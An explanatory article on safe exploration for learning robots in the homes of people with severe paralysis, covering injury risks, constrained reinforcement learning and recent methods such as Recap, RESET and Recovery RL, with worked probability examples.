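# Safe exploration when a robot keeps learning by trial and error in an occupied home

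## Trial-and-error learning beside a person who cannot move away

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without doing serious harm. It is especially hard for assistive robots, the arms that do the fetching, holding and feeding for people who cannot do these things themselves. A robot that learns in the home where it works can adapt to that home, but it has to try actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict, and the person next to it may be unable to move out of the way.

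### The person and the arm

Some assistive arms are mounted on a powered wheelchair. *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living* (Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three such models have reached the market. The prototype in the paper's Swiss study takes commands by touchscreen, voice or the wheelchair's joystick, which some people operate with their chin. Other arms are mounted on a mobile base, which can move up to a bed as easily as to a wheelchair.

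Many of the people who need a robot at home have tetraplegia, a loss of movement, feeling or both in the arms, legs and trunk caused by damage to the spinal cord in the neck. Others have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscle, or advanced muscular dystrophy, in which the muscles waste away. Here, "the resident" means someone who lives with the robot and cannot move away from it or stop it without help.

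People already use arms like these close to their bodies. Spittel, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, followed 85 people with ALS in Germany for whom clinics had recommended a wheelchair-mounted arm. Their own arm function averaged 1.7 out of 12. Fourteen of them later reported on using the robotic arm; ten used it for things like scratching or putting on glasses, and all fourteen felt safe. These reports are encouraging, but the group was small and its members steered the arm themselves.

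A home trial by Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), reported in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, shows how much the steering matters. For twelve days, a 39-year-old man with a complete spinal cord injury at the neck controlled a mobile robot through sleeves that pick up faint muscle signals in the forearms. The robot brought a drink to his mouth and wiped his face. A laser scanner slowed the base near obstacles, but the arm and wrist had no collision prediction, and he watched them through cameras. A steering error brought the arm and wrist into contact with his torso but did not injure him. The stop button, on the robot's head, was for a researcher or caregiver to press, and a researcher stayed nearby throughout. The motors also cut out when they met too much resistance.

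He was also well protected because the robot moved when he gestured and stopped when he relaxed, and he could switch gesture control off by voice. A resident loses this protection when the robot practises on its own, because the arm keeps moving if the resident does nothing. A spoken stop command would restore some of it, at least for a resident who can speak, is awake and has seen the arm coming.

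### Which protections fail, and for whom

Machine safety depends partly on the agility of the person nearby. The International Organization for Standardization's draft of its new general standard for machinery, ISO 12100 (ISO, 2025), defines risk by the severity of a harm and its probability. The probability depends on how exposed people are, how often something hazardous happens, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. The draft lists awareness of the risk, reflexes, agility and the possibility of escape as factors in whether they can do so. Warren Forensics gives the same list in its account of ISO 12100, so the list is not unique to the draft.

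These abilities lower the risk for most adults without any work by the designer, but for a resident who cannot move away, the designer has to remove each one from the risk calculation. The table shows what is typical for each condition, though people with the same diagnosis differ a great deal.

| Protection | High, complete spinal cord injury | Late ALS | Advanced muscular dystrophy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
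| Noticing the arm | By sight and sound; no touch below the injury | Sight, hearing and usually touch remain | Sight, hearing and touch remain |
| Stepping or leaning back | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Pushing the arm off | Lost or very weak | Lost | Lost or very weak |
| Pressing stop | Needs a switch at the head, chin or mouth | Needs a special switch, refitted as the disease advances | Often possible with a small switch under a finger |
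| Calling for help | Usually possible, sometimes faintly | Often lost | Usually possible, sometimes faintly |

A stop control takes time to respond, even when the resident can operate it. In the trial by Yang and colleagues, the system needed roughly 240 to 440 milliseconds to accept a gesture. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 6 to 11 centimetres in that time, and it travels further while the resident reacts. ISO treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure, to be used alongside safe design and guards. Designers also may not rely on training or ability instead of making the machine safer where that is practicable.

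The table understates the danger of losing feeling. A resident who cannot feel a gripper pressing on their thigh will not complain, so the pressure can continue until somebody sees it. Billington, Henke and Gater (2022), in *Spasticity Management after Spinal Cord Injury*, explain that painful stimuli below the injury can increase spasticity even when the person does not perceive them. If the injury is at or above the sixth thoracic level, which includes every neck injury, such stimuli can also trigger autonomic dysreflexia, a sudden and dangerous rise in blood pressure. Contact that another person would complain about and shift away from can therefore become a medical emergency.

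A resident who cannot move away may still move involuntarily. Spasticity is an involuntary tightening of muscles from reflexes that the brain no longer damps, and it often comes with spasms. In data from the early 1990s that Billington and colleagues cite, 89% of people with tetraplegia had some degree of it when they went home after the injury. Faster stretches cause stronger tightening, and cold, posture or tight clothing can also trigger it. A quick nudge from a robot could therefore plausibly provoke a jerk, which could carry a hand into the robot arm's path or trap it against the armrest. After such a jerk, a robot that relies on the hand's position from a second earlier would be avoiding the wrong place.

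A push too light to bruise can also harm a person by upsetting their balance. According to *Automatic application of neural stimulation during wheelchair propulsion after SCI*, a minor disturbance can tip over a seated person who has lost control of the trunk, and these falls cause injuries.

The remaining safeguard is a caregiver. Focus groups in *Stakeholders and Contextual Factors in the Implementation of Assistive Robotic Arms* pointed out that people with a robotic arm may still need partial or even continuous help from a caregiver, so somebody is often in the house. But a caregiver cooking in the next room cannot stop an arm that is already moving.

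### How a robot learns from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a robot uses the rewards that follow its own attempts to learn a policy, the rule for choosing its next action based on what it senses.

The robot might be learning to bring a cup with a straw from the bedside table to the resident's mouth. Perhaps ten times a second, its computer reads the state, which consists of camera images, joint angles and the force at the wrist. The policy turns this state into an action, such as moving the gripper five millimetres to the left. The robot then receives a reward, perhaps plus one when the resident drinks, minus one for a spill and zero otherwise. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the cup on the table and ends with a drink, a spill or a time-out. After each episode, somebody has to do a reset by refilling the cup, drying the table and putting everything back. The resident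 cannot do that, so practice also takes up a caregiver's time.

The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward per episode,

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over many episodes, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes early rewards count for more. Nothing in this sum stands for the resident's cheek unless an engineer puts it there.

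The algorithm can only learn from what the robot has tried. If the arm always repeats the best movement found so far, it never finds a better one. There are two common ways to make the arm explore.

The cruder way is for the program to add random noise, a small error, to each action that the policy proposes. Suppose the error is typically five millimetres in each direction. Over ten seconds, at ten actions a second, the errors add up to a typical drift of about five centimetres (five millimetres times the square root of 100) unless the policy corrects for it, which is most of the distance from a mouth to an eye.

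The other way to explore is to try uncertain options on purpose. The program estimates how much reward each action will bring, adds a bonus that is larger the less often the robot has tried something similar, and picks the action with the highest total. This usually wastes fewer attempts, but it steers the arm towards unfamiliar actions. After two hundred approaches from the left, the bonus is larger for coming in from the right, over the pillow.

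Neither method can distinguish harmless novelty from harmful novelty. This problem is worst in model-free learning, where the robot has no internal model to predict the effects of its actions. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) points out that such a robot cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Learning this way may be tolerable when the damage is to a cup, but knowledge of what would injure a resident's eye has to come from a simulator, recorded failures, a physical model, or a limit that an engineer sets in advance, rather than from trials on the resident.

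### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safe exploration, which reduces unsafe actions while the robot learns, from safe execution, which keeps the robot within its constraints once it is in service. A robot can achieve one without the other. It might knock over a hundred cups in a laboratory while learning and still end up with a gentle, reliable policy, or it might learn without incident and then hit somebody in the first home where the bed is higher than the one it trained beside.

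The two kinds of harm call for different evidence. Engineers can test a frozen policy, one that no longer changes once the robot is in the home, thousands of times on dummies and in simulation before anyone lies down next to the robot. During on-site practice, meaning exploration by the physical robot in the home where it serves, the policy keeps changing, so the one that hits the resident may not have existed the day before. ISO has now added unintended self-evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence to its list of reasons a machine may malfunction.

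Researchers were using the term "safe exploration" by 2012, when Javier García and Fernando Fernández published a method that explores outwards from a predefined baseline policy. Somebody had to supply a decent baseline, and that is still the case. In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández divided the field into methods that change what the robot optimises and methods that change how it explores, a division that Zhang and colleagues describe as still in common use. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, listed safe exploration among its five problems. Work continues under the same name, for instance in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026).

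### Rare harm over many attempts

Suppose that a practising robot makes a harmful contact once in 1,000 episodes. The figure is only an illustration, but it sounds fairly safe. If each episode carries the same risk p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful contact in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At an average of one harmful contact per 1,000 episodes, the chance of at least one is about 6% over 65 episodes, 63% over 1,000, and more than 99% over 5,000, where the expected number is five. These are plausible amounts of practice. The household tasks in the trial by Yang and colleagues took between two and thirteen minutes under the man's own control. At five minutes an episode, 65 episodes fit into a long afternoon, and 5,000 take about 417 hours, or an hour a day for a little over a year.

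A robot that has practised for 65 episodes without hurting anyone may still have a substantial risk of causing harm. If the probability of a harmful contact in each episode is p, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 65 episodes the bound is about 4.6%, so at 95% confidence the clean record rules out only rates above roughly one harmful contact in 22 episodes. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without harm, or 250 hours at five minutes each. ISO likewise says that designers should not presume a low risk because there have been few accidents or none.

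Even this is too generous for a learning robot beside a resident, because the formula assumes a constant rate and practice is meant to change the policy. The rate may well fall as the arm improves, but it may also jump when exploration reaches a movement that the first 65 episodes never included. A clean record under last week's policy is therefore weak evidence about this week's. If the policy is frozen, every clean episode under similar conditions adds to the evidence about that policy.

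The other reason is that harm can be counted only if someone notices it. If the resident has no feeling in the leg that the robot's arm pressed on, they may not cry out, and a harmful episode may be recorded as harmless. They also lose the protection that a cry of pain could have given them.

A robot therefore cannot show that its practice is safe simply by practising on the resident for a while. Any assurance has to rest on something else, and there are broadly four ways to look for it:

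- Forbid practice. The robot arrives with a frozen policy, which engineers can test beforehand, and the resident gives up whatever the robot would have gained by adapting to the home.
- Limit practice. The robot explores next to the resident, but within bounds on its movement, speed or force, or under a separate program that can overrule it.
- Confine practice to the harmless parts of a task. A feeding robot might experiment with how to pick up a piece of melon and never with how to bring it to the mouth.
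- Practise when the resident is elsewhere. Nobody is then within reach of the arm, provided that the room really is empty and that someone or something can do the resets.

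## What a home robot gains from practice and loses if practice is forbidden

Forbidding practice is the simplest of these four options. The loss depends on how much a robot improves by practising and whether it has to practise in the home where it serves. One reason to think it does is that every home has different objects in different places. Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for robots, called coping with this variety the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity, in *π0.5* (2025). The company has since published detailed evidence of what practice adds.

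### Why imitation falls short

Many robots that now attempt housework run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Engineers usually start by training it to imitate people who steer a robot through a task many times. The network learns to produce the movements they made in each situation.

According to Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), getting a robot to succeed half of the time by imitating demonstrations is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. The company attributes this to compounding errors. Suppose the gripper closes slightly too high on a cup and tilts it. The demonstrations never showed a tilted cup, because the people giving them gripped it properly. The network has no good example to follow, so its next movement is a worse guess than the last, and the cup ends up on the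 floor. If slips were independent, a task of 20 movements with a 1% chance of a slip at each would have no slips 82% of the time, and the robot might recover in many of the other cases. When errors compound, an early slip makes later ones more likely and can cause the whole task to fail.

The remedy is data on the situations that the robot's own mistakes produce. Somebody's robot has to make those mistakes somewhere.

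### How Recap learns from attempts

Physical Intelligence's method, Recap, combines demonstrations, corrections and practice. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues describe in *π\*0.6* (2025), it works like this:

1. The network trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and many kinds of robot, and then on demonstrations of the task at hand.
2. The robot attempts the task, and a person records whether each episode succeeded. In some episodes an expert operator also watches, takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong, and shows it how to recover.
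3. A second, smaller network, the value function, learns from these episodes to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.
4. A program uses the predictions to label each action as good or bad.
5. The first network trains again on everything, failures included, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is at work, the engineers set that input to "good".

The labelling deserves a closer look. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step it takes, zero at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure. The value V of a promising situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The arms take 50 steps a second, and the "advantage" of an action compares the forecast before it with the forecast one second later:

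A = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₅₀) + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the robot is about to pick up the coffee holder of an espresso machine, and the value function predicts that the task will take 2,000 more steps, or 40 seconds. If the robot grasps the holder well and the prediction a second later is 1,800, the advantage is −50 − 1,800 + 2,000 = +150, where the −50 counts the steps taken in that second. If the robot grasps it at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 2,300, the advantage is −350. The negative advantage marks the grasp as the mistake, even though the robot only gets stuck later, when it tries to fit the holder into the machine. The engineers generally set the advantage threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counts as good, and they always count human corrections as good.

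This reward favours speed, which suits laundry better than bringing a cup to someone's mouth. Amin and colleagues also found that pushing the policy too strongly towards high-advantage actions at run time could make its motions too aggressive, so they used a moderate setting.

In other respects Recap is fairly cautious. The robot mostly does what already looks best, with some variation from randomness in the policy and from human corrections. The policy also stays fixed while the robots collect a few hundred episodes. The engineers then retrain it, and they could test the new version before it goes near a resident.

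### What the practice achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success and throughput (successful completions per hour) on pairs of fixed-base arms. The policies had already learned each task from demonstrations, so the last column of the table shows roughly what practice added.

| Task | Practice episodes | Effect of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300, without corrections | Success was already high; throughput rose by about 50% |
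| Folding eleven kinds of laundry | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | Two rounds of 600 unaided and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled |

Final success rates were near or above 90% on every task except the mixed laundry. Practice could also remove a specific bad habit. The researchers laid out a shirt in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it wrongly, with the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. Similar practice might stop a robot from always tipping a cup at the same point.

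However, throughput on the boxes fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. A household whose robot practised at home would need a way to restore an earlier version if practice made the robot worse.

It also took a lot of work from people, who judged the episodes, reset the scene and made the corrections. A resident might be able to judge episodes by voice or with a switch, but not reset the scene. The espresso task alone took 843 episodes. At the illustrative rate of one harmful contact per 1,000 episodes, that much practice beside a resident would have a 57% chance of causing at least one harmful contact.

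The box robots did practise on site, in the factory they served, but a factory has no residents. Homes were used only after training, when the laundry policy folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, running for over two hours without interruption. That run is good evidence that skill gained elsewhere can carry over to a home. It doesn't show how much of the improvement carried over, because there is no matching run by the earlier policy in the same home.

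### One failure a day

Suppose a resident asks for a drink ten times a day. Each time the robot fails, a caregiver has to help, because the resident cannot pick a cup up off the floor or move a straw that has slipped out of reach. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, it fails twice a day on average. At 90%, it fails once a day on average, and only about 35% of days (0.9¹⁰) pass without a failure. Cutting the failure rate from 20% to 10%, a gain the size of Recap's on its harder tasks, would therefore prevent about 365 calls for help a year.

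It would not let the caregiver go out. For a 90% chance of getting through ten requests without a failure, the robot needs to succeed 99% of the time. Some failures are milder than others. Most of those in box assembly came from running out of time, and bringing a drink late is less serious than spilling it. But somebody still has to be close enough to check which kind of failure occurred.

None of these experiments involved serving drinks to a resident, so the percentages give only a rough idea of the performance that alternatives to on-site practice have to match.

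### Practising in a simulated copy

A robot can make its mistakes in a simulator instead, but it is hard to build one that resembles the place where the robot will work. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this from a single demonstration. A depth camera records one successful attempt by a real robot. AI models then build a virtual copy of the scene and infer what counts as success from the objects' final positions. Before practice begins, a program replays the recorded arm commands in the virtual scene to check that the same grasps happen there. An AI coding agent then writes a control program and revises it based on its failures, over 100 to 320 simulated episodes. The finished program runs on the real robot without further changes.

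The researchers tested the finished programs on four real robots, which did tabletop tasks such as stacking cups and opening a drawer. The robots succeeded in 223 of 280 trials (80%). The three with fixed bases succeeded in 88% of their trials. The fourth, a Unitree G1 humanoid, succeeded in 13 of 40 (about 33%), compared with 84% on the same tasks in simulation. A controller shifts the G1's body whenever its arms move, but the simulated robot had practised with its lower body fixed in place.

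The humanoid's failures were easy to see, but a wrong simulation can also hide a fault during practice. When Sun and colleagues deliberately set the virtual table two centimetres too low, the first draft of the cup-stacking program happened to release the cups at the right height for that table. It succeeded in 98% of practice episodes, so the agent found nothing to fix, and the resulting programs succeeded in only 18 to 20% of attempts in the correct scene. Programs practised in the correct scene reached 96%. Two centimetres is a small error in the height of a bed or an overbed table, which people raise and lower.

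Replaying the demonstration detected every case in which the table had been lowered, and 13 of the 16 errors in size or height that broke a skill. Replay cannot detect errors in weight or friction, so the researchers varied both at random during practice. Among tasks in which an object was three times as heavy as expected, this worked for one and failed for another, which involved a drawer.

The larger gap for a resident is that these virtual scenes contained only a robot, a table and some objects. For a robot to practise bringing a cup to a resident's mouth, the simulator would also have to model the resident's head and posture, and spasms that start without warning. A single demonstration might record the head and posture as they were that day, but it is unlikely to record a useful range of spasms.

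### A frozen policy in an unfamiliar home

In September 2026, the chief executive of Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced that the company had tested its robot in 30 rented San Francisco Bay Area homes that were new to it, without any further training (Adcock, 2026). Using a model called Helix 2.5, the robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

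According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, by Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), Figure's robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, with no credit for partial work, and a single safety intervention made the trial a failure. The robot had learned the three chores beforehand in other places, but the homes and objects were new.

Without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, the model managed only 9%, compared with 56% with it. Data from elsewhere can therefore greatly improve how a frozen policy copes with an unfamiliar home. But 56% is well short of what a resident needs, since the caregiver would have to handle four or five of every ten requests. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, also sees a substantial gap between these results and dependable household work.

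### A general model directing fixed skills

Another approach keeps the robot's movements fixed and has a general AI model choose among them. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 with a small set of skills for walking to a place, picking things up, putting them down and opening drawers. The robot first toured an unfamiliar kitchen, filming and scanning it, and the model built a virtual copy of the room from the recordings. In one demonstration, the robot then gathered up coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons. In the other, it fetched medicine from a drawer and handed it to a person.

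HomeBody adapts to a home without trial and error. A tour updates what the robot knows about the room but does not change its skills, so engineers can test each skill in advance. But they cannot test every order in which the model might combine those skills, and a model that picks the wrong drawer may also pick the wrong medicine. Two demonstrations show that the approach can work, but they are too few to show how often it fails, which a caregiver would want to know.

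*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, general models with suitable software matched or beat specially trained policies on many robot benchmarks. But in tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a trained policy did somewhat worse when a general model supervised it, although the strongest models helped on tasks that the policy could not do alone. A general model may therefore be more useful for unusual requests than for tasks the robot does many times a day, such as bringing a drink.

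### Learning from other robots and from caregivers

Robots can also share experience. Recap pooled the attempts of three or four robots per task into one policy, so no single robot had to make all the mistakes. A manufacturer could do the same across many sites and send the resulting frozen policy to each resident's robot. Sharing is easier between robots with similar bodies. In RESET, the first robot's programs ran unchanged on a second robot with similar arms for five of eight tasks, but for none on a robot with different arms, which had to practise in the virtual scenes itself. Pooling experience keeps exploration away from the resident, but each update still changes their robot overnight and contains nothing about their own bed or body unless their robot supplied it.

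A caregiver could supply some of that by showing the robot what to do. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which caregivers of older adults will guide a pair of robot arms by hand through assistive tasks, over three visits to a research house. An augmented-reality display will let them watch what the robot has learned without the real arms moving. Because the study is still only planned, it is unclear how well caregivers teach without an expert beside them. If it works, the robot will adapt to a home from examples that a person chose, and any trial and error can be confined to the display.

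### Whether the practice has to happen in the resident's home

The closest measurements of how much a robot gains from training in a particular home concern training data in general, not trial and error specifically. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that after training on data from about 104 homes, π0.5 tidied new homes almost as well as a model that had trained in the new homes themselves. Figure's results are similar. Its previous model needed data from the site where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate in 30 homes it had never seen, with half as much data for adapting to the tasks. This comparison is weaker evidence because Figure changed the model and its pretraining at the same time.

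Together these results suggest that, for chores like tidying, data from many other homes can replace most of the data from the home the robot serves. They do not measure what trial and error in that home would add. The box robots improved with practice on site, but Amin and colleagues had no comparison group that practised elsewhere. A proper test would give two copies of a robot the same number of episodes, one in the home it serves and one in other homes, and then compare both in the home being served. None of these studies ran that test. Recap and RESET also report success rates but no rate of harmful contact with people, which is the most important measure here.

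Supporters of on-site practice can still argue that a clumsy robot is itself a hazard, and that a frozen policy which spills one drink in five will go on doing so for years. A rough calculation shows when they would be right. Suppose that practice takes 843 episodes, that each is as dangerous as an ordinary request, and that practice halves the danger of later requests. At ten requests a day, the improved robot avoids as much harm each day as five practice episodes cause, so it takes about 169 days to offset the harm from practice. If practice is five times as dangerous as ordinary service, it takes 843 days, which is longer than many people with late ALS will live. The calculation also assumes that injuries fall in proportion to failed tasks, which may not hold, since a policy that learns to move faster could drop fewer cups but hit people harder.

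Forbidding practice has a downside even if nobody gets hurt. Every request the robot cannot handle goes back to a caregiver, and some residents would accept a degree of risk if it meant needing less help.

But this argument applies to practice anywhere. Running the 843 episodes in a laboratory or somebody else's empty house would be better still if the improvement carried over to the resident's home, because the resident would benefit without the risk. The improvement largely did not carry over for RESET's humanoid, and Figure's robot still failed 44% of the time after all its training elsewhere, but Figure's results don't show how many of those failures would have been prevented by practice in each home.

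A robot can learn much of what makes a home different without experimenting beside the resident. It can measure the height of the bed and learn where the cups are by looking, or from one demonstration. It could learn more by practicing on the food alone, or while the resident is out. The resident's body is harder to learn about, because a robot cannot find out in another home how far this person can turn their head, how firmly a cup may rest against their lip, or what kind of touch sets off a spasm. A therapist can measure some of this and enter it as a limit. The robot could discover the rest only by touching the resident in ways it has not tried before, which is the exploration most likely to hurt them.

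## Learning to avoid harm from recorded failures: constrained reinforcement learning

A robot that explores near the resident needs a measure of harm as well as of success. In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot maximises its reward while keeping the expected harm below a set limit. Many practical versions start from recordings of earlier failures, so the robot does not have to cause every kind of harm to learn about it.

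### A budget for harm

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. At each step the robot receives a cost c alongside the reward r, for example 1 if the arm hurts the resident and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ d,

where d is the budget. If every episode ends at the first harmful contact, the expected cost is simply the probability that an episode includes one.

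Suppose the robot has two ways of bringing a cup to the resident's mouth. Way A is quick and earns 10 points, but it hurts the resident in 2% of episodes. Way B earns 6 points and never hurts anyone. A policy that chooses A with probability q earns 6 + 4q points on average and causes harm with probability 0.02q. If the limit on harm is 1% of episodes, q can be at most one half. The best policy within that limit uses each way half the time, earns 8 points on average and hurts the resident in 1% of episodes. With ten requests a day, the robot would injure the resident about once every ten days.

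The algorithm has solved the formula correctly. Way A earns more reward, so the best policy uses it as often as the budget allows. A budget of zero would leave only way B, but we would then have to know that way B never hurts anyone, and no number of harmless episodes can prove that. The budget also limits only the average harm across all requests. If a fifth of requests come at night, a policy that is harmless by day can hurt the resident in 5% of the night requests and still meet a 1% budget.

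Many algorithms enforce the budget by putting a price on harm. They maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price. The algorithm raises λ when the measured harm is over budget and lowers it when the harm is under budget. In the example, way A is worth 10 − 0.02λ and way B is worth 6, so the two are equal at λ = 200. Below that price the robot always prefers A, and above it the robot always prefers B. At 200, one injury counts for as much as 33 drinks served the harmless way.

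If λ, the penalty weight on harm, starts too low, the algorithm raises it only after recording too much harm. That is tolerable in a simulator, but during practice in the home, the algorithm would be correcting the weight using injuries to the resident.

### Recording failures before practice begins

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) proposed reducing this problem by giving the robot recordings of failures before it began to practise, and by splitting its behaviour between a task policy for earning the reward and a recovery policy for moving away from danger. Later researchers have built on this method.

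The recordings contained violations, events the engineers had ruled out, such as touching an obstacle. To record violations on their physical robot, the researchers placed its instrument at random points and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. They recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which were violations. For a simulated task, in which a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, they recorded 20,000 steps, 363 of which were violations.

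A neural network then learned from the recordings to estimate the risk Q of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if the state is already a violation and 0 if not, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The risk is therefore 1 at a violation and shrinks by the factor γ_risk with each step away from it. Whenever the task policy proposes an action whose risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy still learns from the result as if its own proposal had caused it, so it gradually stops proposing such actions. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task.

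On the physical robot, γ_risk was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.55⁵, or just over 0.05, so the recovery policy takes over at about that point. A collision with a 10% chance exceeds the threshold only when it is one step away. The threshold therefore mostly determines how far ahead the robot reacts, and doesn't guarantee at most one collision in twenty attempts.

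Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. The surgical robot used an overhead camera to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The researchers measured the ratio of successes to violations during learning. This ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the best of five earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times higher on the surgical robot, over three runs. But the ratio is a poor measure of a resident's safety, because it also improves when the robot succeeds more often and causes just as many collisions.

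Several of the earlier methods weighted harm with a multiplier or a fixed penalty, and they were sensitive to the value chosen. For the standard Lagrange method, the best starting value of the multiplier λ ranged from 10 to 5,000 across the seven tasks. Finding it took repeated trial runs, each with violations, which nobody could do beside a resident.

Most of the protection in Recovery RL came from the recordings. Performance in the block task was much worse without them, but fell far less when the researchers stopped updating the risk estimate and the recovery policy during practice. This is encouraging for residents because much of the learning about harm can happen before the robot starts practicing.

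Violations still occurred in most tasks, and the researchers checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when they happened. In the block task it was in control for 95 to 98% of the violations, so the robot had usually detected the danger but failed to escape it. On the surgical robot it was in control for none of them, because the estimated risk had stayed below the threshold until the collision.

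In another version of the block task, a second arm swept back and forth through the workspace. The recovery policy was in control for only 55% or 27% of the violations, depending on its design. The moving arm was evidently hard to anticipate, even though it kept a regular rhythm. The arm of a resident who has spasms would be harder to anticipate because its movements are irregular.

Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot that cannot recover by itself could call a human supervisor. This would help in cases like the block task, if the supervisor arrived in time, but the surgical robot would not have made the call.

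### Looking further ahead, and doing without real failures

Since then, researchers have tried to predict failures better and to make examples of them easier to collect. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) replaces Recovery RL's risk estimate with a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change. Before each action, a program runs the policy a few steps forward in the world model and adds up the predicted failures. If the total is too high, a recovery policy takes over. The paper counts as a failure anything a person has to put right, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

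To make the examples, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes per task steering the robot into failures, out of near-failures and through successful attempts. A Franka robot arm then practised three tasks for 50 episodes each, including one in which a person kept moving a decorative flower into the arm's path. Protection reduced failures by an average of 73.1% compared with the same learning method without it. The protected robot's performance rose by an average of 11.3% over the practice. The failure count covers steps spent in a failed state rather than separate accidents, so it does not give the chance of an accident per episode. The robot checked its surroundings only about five times a second, so an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 5 centimetres between checks.

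The simulated tests ran for much longer, and they show how many failures can still occur with such a method. The table gives the average number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of practice.

| Simulated task | Failure-Aware RL | Same method with Recovery RL's risk estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a puck without losing it over the edge | 951 | 1,251 |
| Hitting a ball into a goal within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 |
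| Pushing a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Pushing an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

The world model helped on every task, most of all with the rolling ball. But the robot broke something 3,393 times, so safe exploration remained far from solved.

Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that avoiding failures speeds up learning, assuming that safe actions serve the task better, on average, than risky ones. This assumption is plausible for the vase, since the robot gains nothing by knocking it over, but false for the two ways of bringing a cup, where the harmful way gets more reward. A robot that presses the cup hard against the lips of someone who cannot pull away might even spill less.

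*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) produced its failures in a simulator, because recording them on a real robot means crashing it. The wheeled robot watches one video of a person doing a household job, such as putting food in an oven, then tries movements close to the person's until it succeeds. Separate networks estimate the risk of six kinds of failure: arm collisions, base collisions, joints at their limits, too much force, a lost grip and a dropped object. The program scores each possible movement by the highest of its six risk estimates and picks the movement with the lowest score. If every option is too risky, the robot reverses its last movement and tries something else. After 50 such attempts, it goes back and changes its grip.

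A person watched the robot attempt seven jobs and flagged 0.6% of its actions as unsafe, compared with 14.2% without the risk estimates. That is a large improvement from using recorded failures, but 0.6% is a rate per action. If a job took 100 actions and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action during the job would be about 45%.

Reversing a movement can close a drawer that the robot has wrongly opened, but Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot undo a drop. It also cannot undo a bruise, and the return path may be blocked if the resident's hand has moved.

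In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues gave the robot a single successful demonstration instead of recorded failures, and kept its exploration close to the demonstrated path. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the path, a program steers it back. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration.

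Two robots learned six tasks this way, including plugging in a USB connector, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training per task, they succeeded in all 50 test episodes for each one. With the same training time, an established method that started from 20 demonstrations succeeded in 0 to 20 episodes per task. The robots could also improve on the demonstrations, with one learned movement taking 54 steps instead of 99.

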